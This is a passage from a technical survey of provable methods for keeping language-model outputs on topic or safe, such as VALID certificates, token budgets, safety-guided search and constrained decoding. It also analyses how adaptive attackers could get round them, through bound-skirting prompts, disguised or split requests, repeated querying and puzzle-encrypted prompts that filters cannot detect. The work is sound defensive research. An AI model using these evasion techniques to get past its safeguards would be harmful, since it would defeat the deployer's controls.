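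A deployer could also use VALID's guide as one of the models. With the base model and the guide as the only two models and s = 1, the theorem gives a set-level bound for every prompt, M(F | x) ≤ R × G(F), because the guide's risk doesn't depend on x. However, the system would almost never answer. For the in-domain response in the earlier worked example, it would accept only about two in every million draws.

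### Token-by-token limits against a trusted model

Rejecting whole responses wastes computation. Two algorithms derived from near access-freeness avoid this by adjusting token probabilities at each step of generation.

*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which combines two models trained on separate parts of the data, split so that no protected work appears in both. At each step, it chooses the next-token distribution that minimises the larger of its two KL divergences from the models. As a result, the text so far stays about equally likely under both models. A passage that only one model has memorised would quickly become much more likely under that model, so CP-Fuse steers away from it. A later version, *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), also combines three models. The protection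 depends on how the training data is split, which an operator using someone else's model can't control.

*Anchored Decoding* needs only one trusted model, S, and works with an existing base model. The operator sets a budget b per token, and the total budget K is b times the maximum length. The algorithm repeats these steps for each token:

1. Both models read the prompt and the text so far and compute their next-token probabilities.
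2. The software computes the budget available for this token, which includes whatever earlier tokens left unspent.
3. If the base model's distribution is within this budget of the trusted model's, measured by KL divergence, the software uses it unchanged. Otherwise, it uses a mixture proportional to S^w × L^(1−w), with the smallest weight w that meets the budget.
4. The software draws a token from the result and deducts the divergence from the budget.

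The token budgets add up because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If M_t and S_t are the two distributions for token t, given the text so far, then:

KL(M(· | x) ‖ S(· | x)) = Σ (over t) E[KL(M_t ‖ S_t)] ≤ K

E is the average over texts the system generates. The equality follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, and the inequality holds because the software keeps the running total within the budget.

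Suppose the base model has memorised a ten-token passage and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.98, while the trusted model gives each one 0.01. With w = 0.5, the mixture gives each token a probability of about 0.41 if we treat all other tokens as one. This uses 1.23 nats of the budget per token, or 12.3 nats for the whole passage.

| | Probability of the passage |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.82 |
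| Mixture with w = 0.5 | 0.00014 |
| Upper limit that follows from a total KL divergence of 12.3 | 0.28 |
| Upper limit if 12.3 bounds the largest log ratio instead | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The third row comes from a general property of KL divergence, which limits M(E | x) to (K + ln 2) / ln(1 / S(E | x)) for any set E. This limit is very loose because KL divergence is only an average log ratio. The paper also proves a limit for a version of the method that bounds the largest log ratio at each step. These bounds add up in the same way, so M(E | x) is at most e^K × S(E | x). In the experiments, this version produced more fluent text at a given level of protection, but its factual accuracy was worse.

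The total budget, K, grows with length, much like VALID's threshold. The paper tests budgets of 0.1 to 20 per token for responses of up to 200 tokens. With a budget of 1 per token, K is 200 for a 200-token response, and neither limit is informative unless the trusted model gives the whole forbidden set a probability below about 10⁻⁸⁷.

Carrying over unused budget can also let memorised text through. If the two models agree on the first 150 tokens, a budget of 1 per token leaves about 150 units for the rest. Copying the memorised text unchanged uses 4.4 units per token, so roughly the next 40 tokens could pass without any adjustment. *Anchored Decoding* reports that copying mostly starts early in a response, and it reduces the initial budget when the prompt itself looks memorised. If this reduction is 2.5 and the budget is 1 per token, the trusted model alone determines the first two tokens,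 and the third has a budget of 0.5. This helps against ordinary copying, but a user can still build up unused budget by asking for a long harmless introduction first.

The budget is the same for every prompt, but the resulting limit varies because the trusted model reads the prompt. As with near access-freeness, the trusted model may repeat a forbidden text that the prompt contains. If an operator hid the prompt from the trusted model, the version with the largest log ratio would guarantee M(F | x) ≤ e^K × S(F) for every prompt, without any abstentions. But once the budget ran out, the system would generate the rest of its response without access to the prompt.

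The experiments measured copying from 16 novels and did not test off-topic answers. The researchers used a base model with 70 billion parameters and a trusted model with 1.8 billion, and examined settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. At these settings, external sources supported 53% of the factual claims in biographies generated with the method, compared with 9% for the trusted model alone and 20% for CP-Fuse. The comparison put CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because the two models' training data had not been split in the way it requires. The researchers suggest using the method to enforce domain restrictions, but a medical deployer would first have to find a trusted model that answers medical questions well and has little knowledge of other subjects.

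### Search guided by learned safety estimates

A deployer without a trusted model may still have a classifier that scores text for safety. Several algorithms use such scores to steer generation, and their theorems assume the scores are correct.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, propose InferenceGuard, which looks for a helpful response whose total harm stays within a budget d. A cost model scores the harm in the text as it grows. The algorithm keeps track of a number z, the safety state, which starts at d:

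z_(t+1) = (z_t − cost of token t) / γ

The experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.999. With γ = 1, a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5, the safety state z falls from 10 to 7, then 3, then −2. In the theory, a response gets an infinite penalty once z is zero or negative.

The theorem concerns the ideal way of choosing tokens, which minimises the average penalty. If this minimum is finite, the ideal method stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. The reason is that an infinite penalty with any positive probability would make the average infinite. The result applies to any prompt for which such a safe way of responding exists, but it doesn't describe the software that people actually run, which works as follows:

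1. Generate a batch of possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. Score each one for helpfulness, with a large penalty if z is not positive. When the cost model can only judge complete responses, a second network, the critic, predicts whether the response will end within the budget.
3. If every continuation gets the penalty, generate another batch with different tokens. After the last permitted batch, keep the continuations anyway.
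4. Continue from the best quarter until the responses are complete, then return the best one.

Because of step 3, the system can return a response that its own cost model scores as unsafe. On a public set of safety-related prompts, InferenceGuard with the critic raised the share of responses within the budget from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca, a model without safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% for Beaver, a safety-trained model. Since 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget, the practical algorithm doesn't meet the theorem's guarantee for the ideal one.

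The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these figures would miss any harm it fails to detect. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but every average cost reported for Beaver is below zero. If individual passages can have negative costs, harmless text could restore budget that harmful text had used up. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter individual tokens. Their method uses a value function V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from the current text. The operator chooses a threshold c, and the software does the following for each token:

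1. Draw several candidate tokens from the base model.
2. Estimate V for the text extended by each candidate, using a small network that reads the base model's internal activations.
3. Use the first candidate whose estimate is at least c.
4. If none qualifies, use the candidate with the highest estimate.

If V is exact and a qualifying token is always available, the filtered system gives a safe response with probability at least c, and never does worse than the base model. This limit is much weaker than VALID's tiny bounds on individual responses, since c = 0.95 still allows one unsafe response in twenty, but it covers all unsafe responses together.

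A second theorem limits unnecessary interventions. Let p be the base model's probability of responding safely to a prompt. Among responses that would have been safe anyway, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most:

c / (1 − c) × (average of (1 − p) / p over the prompts behind these safe responses)

If p is 0.9 for every prompt, this bound is 11% for c = 0.5 and 2.8% for c = 0.2. The bound can fail when V is estimated, but Einbinder and colleagues restore control of the intervention rate by calibrating c on known safe responses, using a conformal method like those described earlier for input detectors. This calibration doesn't restore the safety guarantee, because it uses no unsafe responses.

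A strong jailbreak can also make it likely that no candidate token qualifies. Suppose a prompt leaves the base model with only a 1% chance of responding safely. V is then 0.01 before the first token, which equals the probability-weighted average of V after the first token. Tokens that raise V to 0.5 or more therefore have a combined probability of at most 2%. If the software draws 20 candidates, there is at least a 67% chance that none qualifies, in which case step 4 applies.

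The share of responses judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on a second and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates to test the effect of estimation errors. Filtering still beat a competing method in 14 of 15 settings, although the harmless share fell as low as 85% on one dataset. Random noise is a mild test, because an attacker would look for text on which the network's estimates are consistently wrong. The same Llama model was used to produce the safety labels for training and to judge the results, so its mistakes could affect both.

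*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks text one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time. A guardrail model scores the text at the end of each claim. If the score is too low, the software deletes that claim and generates another. If it keeps failing to generate an acceptable claim, it disturbs the base model's stored internal state to produce more varied text.

One of their theorems states that, without this disturbance, the output follows the base model's distribution restricted to responses the guardrail accepts. The theorem assumes that a bad claim always makes the whole response bad, but even then it doesn't seem to hold in general if the software goes back only one claim. Suppose the base model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and both are acceptable. The guardrail accepts 90% of what follows A and 10% of what follows B. In the restricted distribution, responses starting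 with A are nine times as common as those starting with B. But the software keeps the opening claim and retries only the next one, so it produces both equally often.

Retrying also increases the chance of releasing a forbidden response. If a prompt makes the base model write only forbidden responses and the guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of them, software that retries until something passes will eventually release one of them.

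Kang and colleagues also give a statistical bound on risk, which they define as 1 minus the guardrail's probability that a response is safe. The operator runs the system on calibration prompts and computes an upper limit on the average risk. This limit applies to prompts that resemble the calibration set. It doesn't account for the guardrail's errors, because the guardrail's own score defines the risk. To bound actual off-topic answers, the operator needs correct labels from another source.

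### Grammars and fixed lists of answers

Some chatbots and software assistants don't need free text at all. In constrained decoding, the operator provides a formal description of every permitted output. This can be a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts, or simply a list. For each token, the software does the following:

1. Work out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output.
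2. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draw a token.

Every output outside the permitted set has a probability of exactly zero, whatever the prompt. The software has to discard any output that reaches its length limit before it is complete. The guarantee depends only on correct software and a correct description of the permitted outputs, not on any model's estimates.

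A grammar usually limits the form of an output, not its topic. For example, an appointment system might require a record with a date, a department and a note for the doctor. If the note can contain any text, a user can ask the model to write a plan for tax fraud there, and the record will still fit the grammar. The system can guarantee limits on topic only if every field has a fixed list of values or the operator applies another method, such as VALID, to the free text.

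Suppose a clinic's booking assistant has three permitted replies: "Booking confirmed", "Booking cancelled" and "Please call the clinic". An attacker asks for a poem, and the base model gives "Booking" a probability of 0.003 as the first token and "Please" a probability of 0.001. After "Booking", it gives "confirmed" and "cancelled" 0.002 each. After "Please", it gives the rest of the third reply 0.8. The table compares constrained decoding with a method that computes the base model's probability for each complete reply and rescales the three results.

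| Reply | Probability under the base model | Token by token | By complete reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking confirmed | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| Booking cancelled | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| Please call the clinic | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 98.5% |
| Any poem | Nearly 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither method can produce a poem, but three times out of four the token-by-token method tells the user about a booking that doesn't exist. It chooses "Booking" before taking into account how unlikely both continuations are, as in the example with claims A and B. Scoring the complete replies avoids this problem and is easy when the list is short. The operator should also include a reply for requests the assistant can't handle, because the software has to choose something from the list.

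Limiting a model to a closed list of replies doesn't stop users from giving those replies another meaning. An attacker could write, "Answer 'Booking confirmed' if this deduction is legal and 'Booking cancelled' if it isn't." If the list has three replies, each answer can convey at most 1.6 bits of information, but an attacker can get more by asking many questions.

This method could also work for the assistant discussed earlier, which must never issue any of 300 commands. If the commands it is allowed to issue also form a closed list, restricting its output to that list eliminates the risk of it issuing a forbidden one. A medical chatbot could similarly choose from several thousand answers that doctors have approved, but it could then no longer adapt an answer to the patient's question.

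### Choosing a method

For the table, we assume that attackers can write any prompt. Where a method suits several uses, we list the one most relevant to keeping a chatbot on topic.

| Method | What it limits | Prompts covered | What the deployer must trust | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Probability of each forbidden response separately | Every prompt | The test set represents the forbidden set | Free text in a domain very unlike the forbidden subjects |
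| Consensus sampling | Total probability of any set of responses | Prompts on which at least s models are safe | Enough independent, safe models that often agree | Short answers, when one model may be compromised |
| CP-Fuse | Text that only one model has memorised | Prompts on which the models don't share the problem | A clean split of the training data | Copyright protection; little use for topics |
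| Token budget with KL divergence | Average divergence from a trusted model | Every prompt, but the trusted model may follow the attack | The trusted model's behaviour on each prompt | Free text, when a good specialised model exists and abstaining is unacceptable |
| Token budget with the largest log ratio | Total probability of any set, relative to the trusted model | As above; every prompt if the trusted model can't see it | As above | The same uses, when rare failures matter |
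| InferenceGuard | Total cost according to a cost model | In theory, prompts with a safe way of responding | The cost model, the critic and the search | Reducing harm in ordinary use |
| Value-filtered decoding | Probability of an unsafe response; unnecessary interventions | Prompts for which qualifying tokens exist | The estimated value function | Reducing harm while changing few good answers |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Average risk according to a guardrail | Prompts like the calibration set | The guardrail | Long answers, where early correction saves work |
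| Grammar with free-text fields | Form of the output | Every prompt | The grammar and the software | Output that other software has to read |
| Closed list of answers | Everything outside the list, at exactly zero | Every prompt | The list and the software | Bookings, commands, routing and approved answers |

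## Testing the bound against adversarial prompts

No prompt can make a response more likely than its atomic certificate allows, as long as the deployed software satisfies the assumptions of VALID's theorem. An attacker may still obtain content the deployer doesn't want, even when every certificate holds. A useful security test therefore has to check both whether the software satisfies those assumptions and what unwanted content an attacker can obtain within the bound.

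### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants a particular response y from an unprotected model looks for the prompt x that maximises L(y | x). Emde and colleagues prove that the best prompt against VALID with one attempt solves a different problem:

maximise L(y | x) over all prompts x, subject to L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side is the acceptance limit. If the base model's probability for y is above this limit, the check rejects y and the attacker never receives it.

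They illustrate this with the response "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts: "What does a cow drink?", "Which animal drinks milk?" and an instruction to repeat the sentence. Suppose the check accepts this sentence only if the base model's probability of writing it is at most one in a million. After "What does a cow drink?", the probability is 0.01, so the check rejects the sentence. The instruction to repeat the sentence also fails because it raises the probability to, say, 0.9, although such a direct request would help against an ordinary model. If "Which animal drinks milk?" lowers the probability to one in ten million, the check accepts the sentence, but the attacker needs about ten million requests to see it. Even the best possible prompt, with a probability exactly at the limit, would produce it only about once in a million requests.

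If the model gets more than one attempt, the attacker also benefits when the check rejects the base model's other responses to the prompt, because each rejection gives the model another chance to write y. The factor T in the certificate already accounts for this.

Emde and colleagues argue that VALID may be harder to attack than the base model alone. The attacker has to solve a constrained problem, and the limit applies to the whole response and doesn't split into limits for each token. Attackers can often download the base model, but the guide is likely to be private, so they would have to estimate the ratio between the two models from what the system accepts.

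These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't measure it. Each released response also reveals something about the guide. Anyone who knows the operator's system prompt and can compute L(y | x) learns that G(y) is at least L(y | x) / 2^(kN). The certificate doesn't depend on secrecy, so an attacker with a full copy of the guide could find better prompts but couldn't change the limit.

A more serious gap in the argument is that it assumes the attacker wants one exact text. Most attackers would accept any wording, so with one attempt their problem is:

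maximise, over all prompts x, Σ (y in F with L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)) L(y | x)

This sum is largest when the base model spreads its probability over many forbidden wordings that each stay below their limits. In the earlier example with 25 alternatives per token, the sum reaches 1 even though no certificate fails. Even if it is hard to keep one text just below its limit, it may not be hard to obtain some forbidden text.

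### Unwanted content within the bound

An adversarial prompt can try to raise the guide's score by making the base model copy a strange string from the prompt before the forbidden text. The theorem covers the combined response, so the guide's low probability for the string lowers the bound. Suppose the string has six tokens with a guide probability of 0.001 each, and k = 2. The string then multiplies the bound by 4⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. In the worked example, the guide gives each token of a 20-token forbidden text a probability of 0.01. The string would have to raise this to more than 0.052 to offset the reduction. If it raised the probability to 0.1, the bound on the combined text would be 4.5 × 10⁻²³, which is about 400,000 times the certificate for the forbidden text alone but still very small.

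Emde and colleagues doubt that this attack would work, partly because the guide was never trained on the forbidden material. But the base model writes the text, and the attack only needs the guide to give it a moderate probability. Their argument is also weaker for PRISM, whose guides start from a general model that may have been pretrained on such material.

An attacker can offset forbidden tokens much more easily with ordinary in-domain text than with a strange string. Each token of medical prose in the worked example has a log ratio of 1 bit, which leaves 1 spare bit when k is 2. If a prompt makes the base model copy a forbidden passage with a probability of 0.98 per token, each copied token has a log ratio of 6.6 bits and needs 4.6 spare bits. Forbidden tokens can then make up at most 18% of an accepted response, compared with 43% when the base model gives each of them a probability of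 0.1. A deployer could make this attack harder by also applying the check to every stretch of, say, 20 tokens. The theorem would still hold, because rejecting more responses can't make an accepted one break its bound, but the system would lose more legitimate answers.

An attacker can also try to phrase forbidden content in the language of the domain, for example as tax advice that reads like a patient leaflet. The theorem gives each wording its own bound, but a test set won't contain most wordings. If a new wording raises the guide's per-token probability from 0.01 to 0.03, the bound on a 20-token response rises from 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, a factor of 3.5 billion.

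Zhang and colleagues designed PRISM partly to catch such disguises. It worked well on the mathematics questions disguised as medical stories, but those questions were a fixed set, and an attacker would keep changing the disguise until PRISM missed it.

Some harmful content falls within the domain. Emde and colleagues mention a meal-planning tool that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. A guide trained on recipes would assign high probability to most of the tokens in such a recipe. Suppose a 60-token recipe names a cleaning product three times, and the log ratio is 13 bits for each of those three tokens and 1 bit for each of the other 57. The total is 96 bits, below the limit of 120 bits for k = 2, so the check accepts the recipe.

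The theorem still gives a correct bound for this recipe, but the bound may be too high to be useful. The domain certificate doesn't cover the recipe unless the deployer put it in the forbidden set. A deployer worried about harmful advice within the domain needs a separate safeguard.

Users can also divide a request into harmless-looking parts. The theorem applies to every turn of a conversation, because x can include everything written so far, but it does not directly limit what a user can assemble from several responses. In the earlier example of a text requested in four pieces, the attacker gains only by repeating the requests that fail, because the chance of receiving all four pieces in four consecutive requests is at most 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸, the same as the bound on the whole text.

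Divided requests are a bigger problem when each part of the answer is legitimate by itself, because the check is supposed to let those parts through. Emde and colleagues don't include divided requests in their list of limitations. A deployer would have to monitor whole conversations, and possibly several by the same user, to catch them.

### Repeated requests

Let p be a bound, valid for every prompt, on the probability that one request causes some unwanted event, such as any response from the forbidden test set. For an attacker who sends n requests:

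P(at least one success) ≤ n × p

If each prompt succeeds with probability at most p, whatever has happened so far, then adding up these probabilities shows that the chance of at least one success in n prompts is at most np. This holds even if the attacker studies each response before writing the next prompt. If the prompts are independent and each succeeds with probability exactly p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small.

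The same step doesn't work for a bound that holds on average over a distribution of prompts, such as the one Lamb and colleagues prove for judges, because an attacker who learns from earlier responses changes the distribution.

The table shows np for three senders.

| Sender | Requests in a year | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An occasional user | 200 | 0.02% | 0.00002% | 0.00000002% |
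| An attacker sending one request every ten seconds | 3.15 million | No useful limit | 0.32% | 0.0003% |
| All users of a service with ten requests per second | 315 million | No useful limit | 32% | 0.03% |

A bound of one in a million per request is therefore useless against a persistent attacker, even if it is reassuring for an occasional user. The deployer has to decide how many requests n the guarantee should cover, choose a tolerable probability δ of any failure across all of them, and make sure that the per-request bound p is at most δ / n.

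For example, suppose the deployer accepts a 1% chance of success per attacker per year and allows each account 1,000 requests a day. Then n is 365,000, and p must be at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The guarantee depends on the rate limit. An attacker with a hundred accounts can send a hundred times as many requests, which raises the bound on their chance of success from 1% to 100%. A bound for all traffic over a period requires a smaller p, but the deployer doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

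### Repeated use of near access-free models

Near access-freeness, the copyright definition that inspired VALID, also fails to control repeated use. Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy it with an arbitrarily small k and still let a user reconstruct the entire training dataset. The user succeeds with probability above 99%, using a number of prompts that grows only polynomially with the length of the dataset and with 1/k.

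An example with k = 1 shows how this is possible. The safe model ignores its prompt and answers with a random bit, so it reveals nothing about the dataset. The other model answers prompt i with the i-th bit of the dataset, with probability 1. The safe model gives that bit a probability of 0.5, so the log ratio is 1 bit, which the definition allows. A user can therefore extract a million-bit dataset with a million prompts. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit a probability of at most 0.536, but a user who repeats each prompt about a thousand times and takes the most common answer will still get each bit right about 99% of the time.

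The theorem shows that such models exist, not that ordinary ones behave this way. Cohen says that near access-freeness may still provide useful protection in many natural settings. The same reasoning applies to very short answers from VALID. "Yes" has two tokens, including the end marker, so the acceptance limit with k = 2 is 16 × G(y). If the guide gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of at least 1/16 each, their certificates are 1 or more and don't restrict the answers. Each answer can then reveal up to one bit. A 20-token text from Gemma 2's vocabulary contains at most about 360 bits, so a few hundred answers could, in principle, reveal a text whose own certificate is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

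Cohen also describes a failure that needs only one prompt. One of the algorithms by Vyas and colleagues combines two models and guarantees a value of k that depends on the prompt. With a specially designed training method, a prompt that describes only the ideas of a book can make the combined model always print the whole book. The guarantee still holds, but only because k for that prompt is too large to be meaningful. VALID avoids this because its bound is the same for every prompt.

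To deal with repeated use, the paper proposes a definition that covers whatever a user produces after interacting with the model over any number of prompts. The domain certificates discussed here cover only one response at a time, so the deployer has to add the limit for repeated use separately.

### Assumptions in the deployed system

An attacker may find it easier to exploit a mistake in the software than to find a clever prompt. VALID's theorem applies only if the deployed system meets several conditions:

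- **Exact likelihoods.** If the check underestimates log₂ L(y | x) by up to e bits, the bound becomes 2^e times larger. An error of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 200 tokens, which makes the bound about a thousand times larger. Such errors could arise if the software generates text at one numerical precision and scores it at another.
- **The same sampling settings.** If an engineer changes the temperature or the token restrictions in the generator, the check needs the same change.
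- **A check on the full output.** Many chatbots display text while the model is still writing. With VALID, the software has to hold back the entire response until the check is complete, because a user who has already read a forbidden answer loses nothing when the system rejects it. The certificate also doesn't cover text that the software adds or translates afterwards.
- **A guide that never sees the prompt.** Giving the guide the conversation history would break this condition, because the history contains the user's earlier messages.
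- **A fixed number of attempts.** If an app automatically resends a request after an abstention, those attempts count too. An app that runs the whole procedure three times makes the bound three times larger.

The certificate also applies to a sequence of tokens rather than to the text the user sees. Different sequences can produce the same text, for example by splitting a word in different places, so the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences.

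The guarantee can still hold for models that write hidden reasoning before they answer, because the bound covers every prompt and the check can treat the reasoning as part of the prompt. But a model that has already drafted its answer in the reasoning may give the final text a probability close to 1. The log ratio would then be high even for good answers, and the system could reject many of them.

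The bound depends on k, T, N and the guide, but not on the base model. An operator can therefore rewrite the system prompt, or switch to a newer base model with the same vocabulary, without recomputing the certificate. They would still need to measure the false rejection rate again.

### Published attacks

There appears to be no published adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, on VALID or PRISM. Emde and colleagues analyse the attacker's problem mathematically, but their main experiments use prompts from ordinary datasets. Zhang and colleagues' disguised mathematics questions are closer to an attack, but nobody adapted them to the guide's decisions.

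The nearest evidence concerns CP-k, the copyright algorithm that VALID resembles. Cohen discusses VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that reliably made a protected model produce outputs infringing on a chosen work, without access to the model's internals. They attacked a version of CP-k that differed from the original, so it is uncertain how well the original would have resisted the attack.

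*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that offer no guarantees. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

An adaptive test of VALID should measure the total share of forbidden responses that the best available prompts can produce, since the certificate doesn't limit this share. The test can also reveal software bugs. If a response with a certificate of 10⁻²⁰ appears even once in a million test requests, a bug is a far more likely explanation than chance.

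### Computational limits of filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that some harmful prompts and outputs cannot be recognised by any efficient filter.

Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

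The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve. In the version they use, the creator multiplies two secret primes to get n, and the puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

for a random number r and a large number t. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else is believed to have to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

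The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose its words, so the attacker gives it these bits instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt. The language model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle cannot detect the request.

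Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. In these cases, a filter fails even if it has far more computing time than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For every language model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

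The paper acknowledges that the model in its main theorem may behave in a contrived way, since ordinary chatbots don't solve puzzles hidden in the wording of a prompt. It argues that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cites a flaw in Ethereum contracts (programs that handle digital money) that seemed contrived until attackers used it to steal over 60 million dollars in 2016. Still, the theorems prove only that such models exist, not that a particular filter fails on a particular chatbot.

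None of this contradicts VALID's theorem. VALID works without recognising adversarial prompts, because its bound is the same for every prompt. The bound would hold even for a model that solves hidden puzzles, as long as the software samples each token from the probabilities used in the check. VALID also uses the base model's probabilities, whereas the output filters in the impossibility theorem use only the text.

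The result limits what a guide can recognise. The guide's score is an efficient computation on the text, so if no efficient test can separate certain harmful texts from ordinary medical answers, the guide's scores can't either, however well it is trained. Each harmful text could still have a tiny certificate, but there may be so many such texts that the system often produces one.

The theorem matters less for keeping a chatbot on topic than for preventing harm in general. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to judge. They are concerned with cases like a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Tax advice in plain English is easy to distinguish from medical advice, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt that a guide can tell them apart. Dangerous medical advice that reads like good medical advice is much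 closer to the cases they describe.

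## Cost and use with larger models and broader domains

For each request, VALID generates up to T complete responses with the base model and scores each one with the guide. Emde and colleagues consider the guide's share of this computation small because their guides are "orders of magnitude smaller" than the base models. In their three setups, the base model had about 24 to 77 times as many parameters as the guide.

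### Computation for one request

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates or scores. The medical guide has 184 million parameters, so it adds 2.3% to the computation for each attempt when the base model has eight billion. A guide with one billion parameters, the size PRISM uses, adds 12.5%.

The table shows this compute multiplied by the expected number of attempts when T is 5. One unit is the compute the base model alone uses for one response.

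| Chance of rejection per draw | Expected attempts | Cost with 184M guide | Cost with 1B guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.12 | 5.63 |

The number of attempts affects compute far more than the size of the guide does. If 95% of requests are legitimate and the check rejects each response to them with probability 0.1, but it rejects every response to the 5% that are off-topic, the average compute per request with the small guide is 1.34. The off-topic requests account for almost a fifth of that.

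These figures leave out the prompt, which the base model has to process but the guide never does. The software can store the result of processing the prompt and reuse it for later attempts, so extra attempts add proportionally less computation when the system prompt is long and the answers are short. The guide also takes less time than its share of the computation suggests, because it can score all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the base model generates them one at a time.

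### Waiting for the first word

Most chatbots show each word as the model writes it. VALID has to complete and check the whole response before showing any of it, because a late token can still push the log ratio above the limit. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits six seconds for a 300-token answer if the first attempt passes, and 30 seconds if only the fifth does.

An operator can shorten the wait by drawing all T responses at the same time. The chance that a response y is among them is at most T × L(y | x), so the bound holds whichever accepted response the software releases, including the first to finish. But nearly every request then uses as much compute as T attempts.

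The guide can also score a draft while the base model is still writing it, and the software can abandon the draft once its log ratio is far above the limit. This loses a few responses whose ratio would have come back under the limit, but the bound still holds because stopping early only adds rejections.

To show part of a response early, the software has to check that part first. Suppose it divides the response into m segments of 30 tokens, tests each one against the limit of k bits per token, and redraws a failed segment until it has made T attempts. If the guide scores each segment given the earlier ones, the bounds multiply:

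M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T^m × G(y)

With one attempt per segment, the bound is the same as VALID's with T = 1. With five attempts per segment and ten segments, the factor T^m is about 9.8 million, whereas VALID's factor would be 5. The check also becomes stricter, because every segment must pass. If each segment has a 2% chance of rejection and gets only one attempt, about 16% of ten-segment answers break off after the user has started reading.

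Neither VALID paper tests this variant. Kang and colleagues designed their claim-by-claim method for streaming, but it relies on a guardrail's score and gives no comparable bound. LiteLLM, software that sends requests to many companies' models, lets a guardrail block a response during streaming, but that would be too late for VALID.

### Model sizes and domains tested so far

Emde and colleagues used base models with about 2.6 billion and 8 billion parameters in three narrow domains. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model and added tests on chat logs, mathematics and false medical claims. No published test of either method appears to use a larger base model.

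Larger guides trained from scratch are also untested. Emde and colleagues left them out because few such models exist for a single domain, so results from them would not show what an operator with limited resources could expect. Among their three medical guides, the larger ones allowed a lower threshold k at the same false rejection rate.

### A stronger base model

Changing the base model doesn't alter the certificate for a given guide and threshold. But the operator may need to raise the threshold for a stronger model, because a stronger model may assign higher probability to the wording it generates.

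Suppose the base model gives each in-domain token a probability of l, while the guide gives it g_in and gives each forbidden token g_out. The lowest threshold that accepts in-domain responses is k = log₂(l / g_in). With one attempt, the bound on a forbidden response of N tokens is then:

(l × g_out / g_in)^N

The table uses the guide from the earlier worked example, with g_in = 0.05 and g_out = 0.01.

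| Base model's probability per in-domain token | Lowest k | Bound on a 20-token forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.9 | 4.17 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 4.32 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The loss is large but limited, because l can't exceed 1. In the last row, the bound depends only on how well the guide distinguishes the two kinds of text.

The constriction ratio can stay the same despite this loss. If the base model also gives forbidden tokens a probability of l when a user asks for them, the ratio is 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, in every row.

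The available evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that generated responses needed a lower threshold than dataset responses for all five of the VALID guides they tested. With k chosen by Youden's J, the thresholds were 6.2 for generated responses and 6.9 for dataset responses with the guide trained on 20,000 pairs, and 3.7 and 4.8 with the guide trained on 200,000 pairs. Generated responses should need the higher threshold, because a model usually gives its own wording a high probability, but machine-written text may be easier for the guides to predict too. Youden's J also depends on the forbidden responses, so these thresholds aren't conclusive. An operator who changes to a larger base model could fine-tune the guide on that model's answers to raise g_in.

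### Longer responses

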